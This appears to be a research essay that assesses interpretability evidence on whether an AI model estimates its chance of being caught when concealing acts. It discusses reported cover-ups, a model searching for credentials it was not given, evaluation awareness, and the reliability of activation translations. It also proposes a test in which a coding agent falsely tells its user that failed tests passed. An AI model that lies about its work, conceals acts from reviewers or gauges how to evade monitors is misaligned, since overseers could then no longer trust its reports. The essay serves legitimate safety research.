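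Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the more systematic method used in their system card. An investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores a given internal state from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the state to a concrete choice the model made. For evaluation awareness, 43 percent of the audit transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

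A scale like this could also record concern about suspicion, and would be better than picking out striking cases. But it measures how well the evidence links a model's state to its choice. A transcript could score 10 because the model plainly hid something out of fear of being caught, whether it estimated the risk at 5 percent or 95 percent.

### Labels and selected examples

A label briefly summarizes many texts, so it can usually be interpreted in more than one way. In the classifier case, the pattern labels suggest that the model was hiding something it thought was wrong, while the translations suggest that it regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic reconciles the two by concluding that the patterns tracked getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

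Another transcript in the Mythos Preview card shows that a pattern's label can overstate what happened. The model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution that harmed nobody, yet a pattern labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic thinks the model may have represented emptying the files as ignoring an implied restriction. That could be right, but the pattern might also respond to anything that resembles using a forbidden substitute.

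A label also doesn't show how a pattern affects behaviour. Anthropic artificially strengthened a pattern labelled "unsafe and risky code" in a session where the model was searching for login credentials it hadn't been given. The model searched less, often because it refused to continue. Weakening the pattern also reduced the searching, but the model then continued the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad behaviour more common and a larger one made it less common. If patterns for avoiding suspicion work similarly, strong activity could accompany either hiding an act or admitting it.

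Anthropic's automated search flagged a transcript if a pattern was more active than in 99 percent of a comparison set. About 1 percent of ordinary transcripts would therefore be flagged for any one pattern, and with fifty unrelated patterns, about 39 percent would be flagged for at least one. Anthropic reduced these false alarms by discarding groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction, and then reviewing the most worrying groups by hand. This is a sensible way to find transcripts worth investigating, but it can't show how often the secrecy patterns are active when a model is doing something harmless, such as planning a surprise party. Without that figure, nobody can say how strongly the patterns indicate concealment.

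### How far the translations can be trusted

Translations of activations into text are easier to read and believe than the activation patterns themselves. Anthropic explains that these translations can't be checked directly because nobody knows what thoughts an activation encodes. Training rewards text from which the activation can be accurately reconstructed, but such text isn't necessarily true.

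*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does. Similarly, if everyone in an office calls a very short man Lofty, the nickname identifies him even though it describes him wrongly. The phrase "avoid suspicion" could likewise help the second network find the activation that goes with having seen a leaked answer, even if the model was not trying to avoid suspicion.

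The translations also contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that when a text mentioned a historical dynasty, the translation might name a particular king the text didn't. The theme was usually right even when the details were false, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The repeated references to detection in the cover-up cases therefore deserve some weight. But the translations are better evidence that a model is concerned about being noticed than that it has estimated its chances of being caught, as in "the reviewer will probably miss this".

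More training doesn't necessarily make translations of activations more reliable. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that under the usual training method, translations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. A different training objective kept the gains while limiting the increase in unsupported details. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) also tried to reduce such details, by recovering the source text from an activation and having a separate model answer questions about it. Their method recovered the gist of the text better than the strongest alternative, by up to 17 percentage points. But an outside observer could already have read the source text, so recovering it more accurately doesn't help uncover any private estimate the model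 has of whether it is under suspicion.

The usual objection to translators is that they may just be rewriting the nearby text, in which case they would mention suspicion whenever the conversation did. This worry is reasonable because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained their translator on summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and that training alone gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4.

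There is evidence that translators can do more. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Three of these models, each with a different secret word, received the same text, and the translator gave a different answer for each. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) translated the difference between such a model's activation and that of the model it was made from, and recovered the secret word for most of the models.

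So a translator can find something that doesn't appear in the text. But a secret word is a much easier target than a model's estimate of whether it has been detected, because the researchers know the word and deliberately trained the model to have it.

Different tools can also give different results. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built a second measure of evaluation awareness from prompts with and without a statement that they were tests. This measure was somewhat noisy and correlated only weakly with the results from the translations.

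In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read internal activity, because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That leaves less for an ordinary monitor to read. But if the tools still need improving and evaluating, it is too early to rely on them heavily. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits.

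### From concern to an estimate

Even if every label and translation in the cover-up cases were accurate, several other things would have to be true for the cases to show that the model could tell whether it had been caught.

To be concerned with suspicion, a model would have to represent what might look suspicious, and the leaked-answer case is good evidence that it did. That representation would also have to affect what the model does. It probably did, given the extra uncertainty the model claimed, but Anthropic's account of the two cover-ups doesn't include an experiment in which changing the internal activity changed the behaviour.

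The model would also need some sense of how likely it is to be caught, and the evidence doesn't show that it has one. A shoplifter who hides a book under her coat knows that carrying it openly would look bad, but she may have no idea whether her chance of being stopped is one in three or one in thirty. If the pattern for avoiding suspicion is more active during one lie than another, the model may think the first lie is more likely to be caught, or it may have taken more trouble to hide that lie and think it safer.

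Finally, the model's estimate would have to be right, and checking that requires verdicts on both caught and missed acts. Anthropic could only publish the cover-ups it found, so the published set contains no acts that escaped everyone, and AUROC is undefined for it. The card also doesn't report what a monitor concluded about the two acts at the time, which is what the model would have been estimating.

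### Matching the context

Better evidence would be an internal signal that differs between caught and missed lies when the surrounding text is otherwise matched. The text can't match completely, because identical conversations would produce identical activity in the model, apart from rounding. The tester has to vary whatever determines whether the lie is caught while keeping everything else balanced.

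Suppose a coding agent runs two sets of tests, A and B, and one set fails. According to the agent's instructions, a reviewer will receive the log for either A or B. The agent then tells its user that everything passed. The reviewer can catch the lie only with the log for the set that failed. Varying which set fails and which log the reviewer will receive gives four versions of the conversation. In each one, the tester measures the agent's internal activity at the end of the same false sentence.

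| Tests that failed | Log the reviewer receives | Can the reviewer catch the lie? | Activity of a pattern that tracks wording | Activity of a pattern that tracks risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Yes | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A | B | No | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B | A | No | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | B | Yes | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Let $a_{jk}$ be the activity when tests $j$ failed and the reviewer receives log $k$. The comparison is

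$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a_{AA} + a_{BB}) - (a_{AB} + a_{BA})\right]$$

If a pattern responds separately to which tests failed and to which log the instructions mention, then $a_{jk} = u_j + v_k$ and the terms cancel, giving a $\Delta$ of 0. This is true of the first pattern in the table, although its activity varies a good deal. For the second pattern, $\Delta$ is 0.3. A general worry about reviewers would also cancel, since every version has a reviewer.

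A pattern could still pass by responding only to the same letter appearing twice. To rule this out, the tester can add versions in which the reviewer receives every log except the one named. A repeated letter then means that the lie is safe, so a signal for risk should track whether the lie is safe, not whether the letter repeats. The tester should also include runs in which the agent honestly reports the failure. A pattern that only registers that the reviewer has the relevant log would be just as active in those runs, even though there is no lie to catch.

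This would show that the network combines information about its lie with information about the monitor. To show a graded estimate, the tester needs many lies of one kind, some caught and some missed, and a signal that ranks them correctly. There are so many candidate signals that some will seem to work by chance. With 40 caught lies and 60 missed ones, the best of 10,000 unrelated, meaningless signals would have an AUROC of about 0.73. The tester should therefore choose the signal on one set of lies and score it on another, as with the wording of a question. She should also compare it with an outside model that reads the same text and with randomly chosen directions, which did about as well as the real detector in the earlier work on spoken evaluation awareness.

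A signal that passed all these tests might still be information that the network holds but never uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a way to test whether it is used. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the text translation of its activations so that it was about a mouse. They then converted the original and edited texts back into activations and steered the model along the difference between the two. About half the time, the rhyme changed as intended. A tester could similarly edit a translation about the reviewer, so that it expects the lie to pass instead of being noticed. If the agent then gave a lower estimate of its chance of being caught and became less willing to correct its story, it would be using the signal as an estimate of detection.
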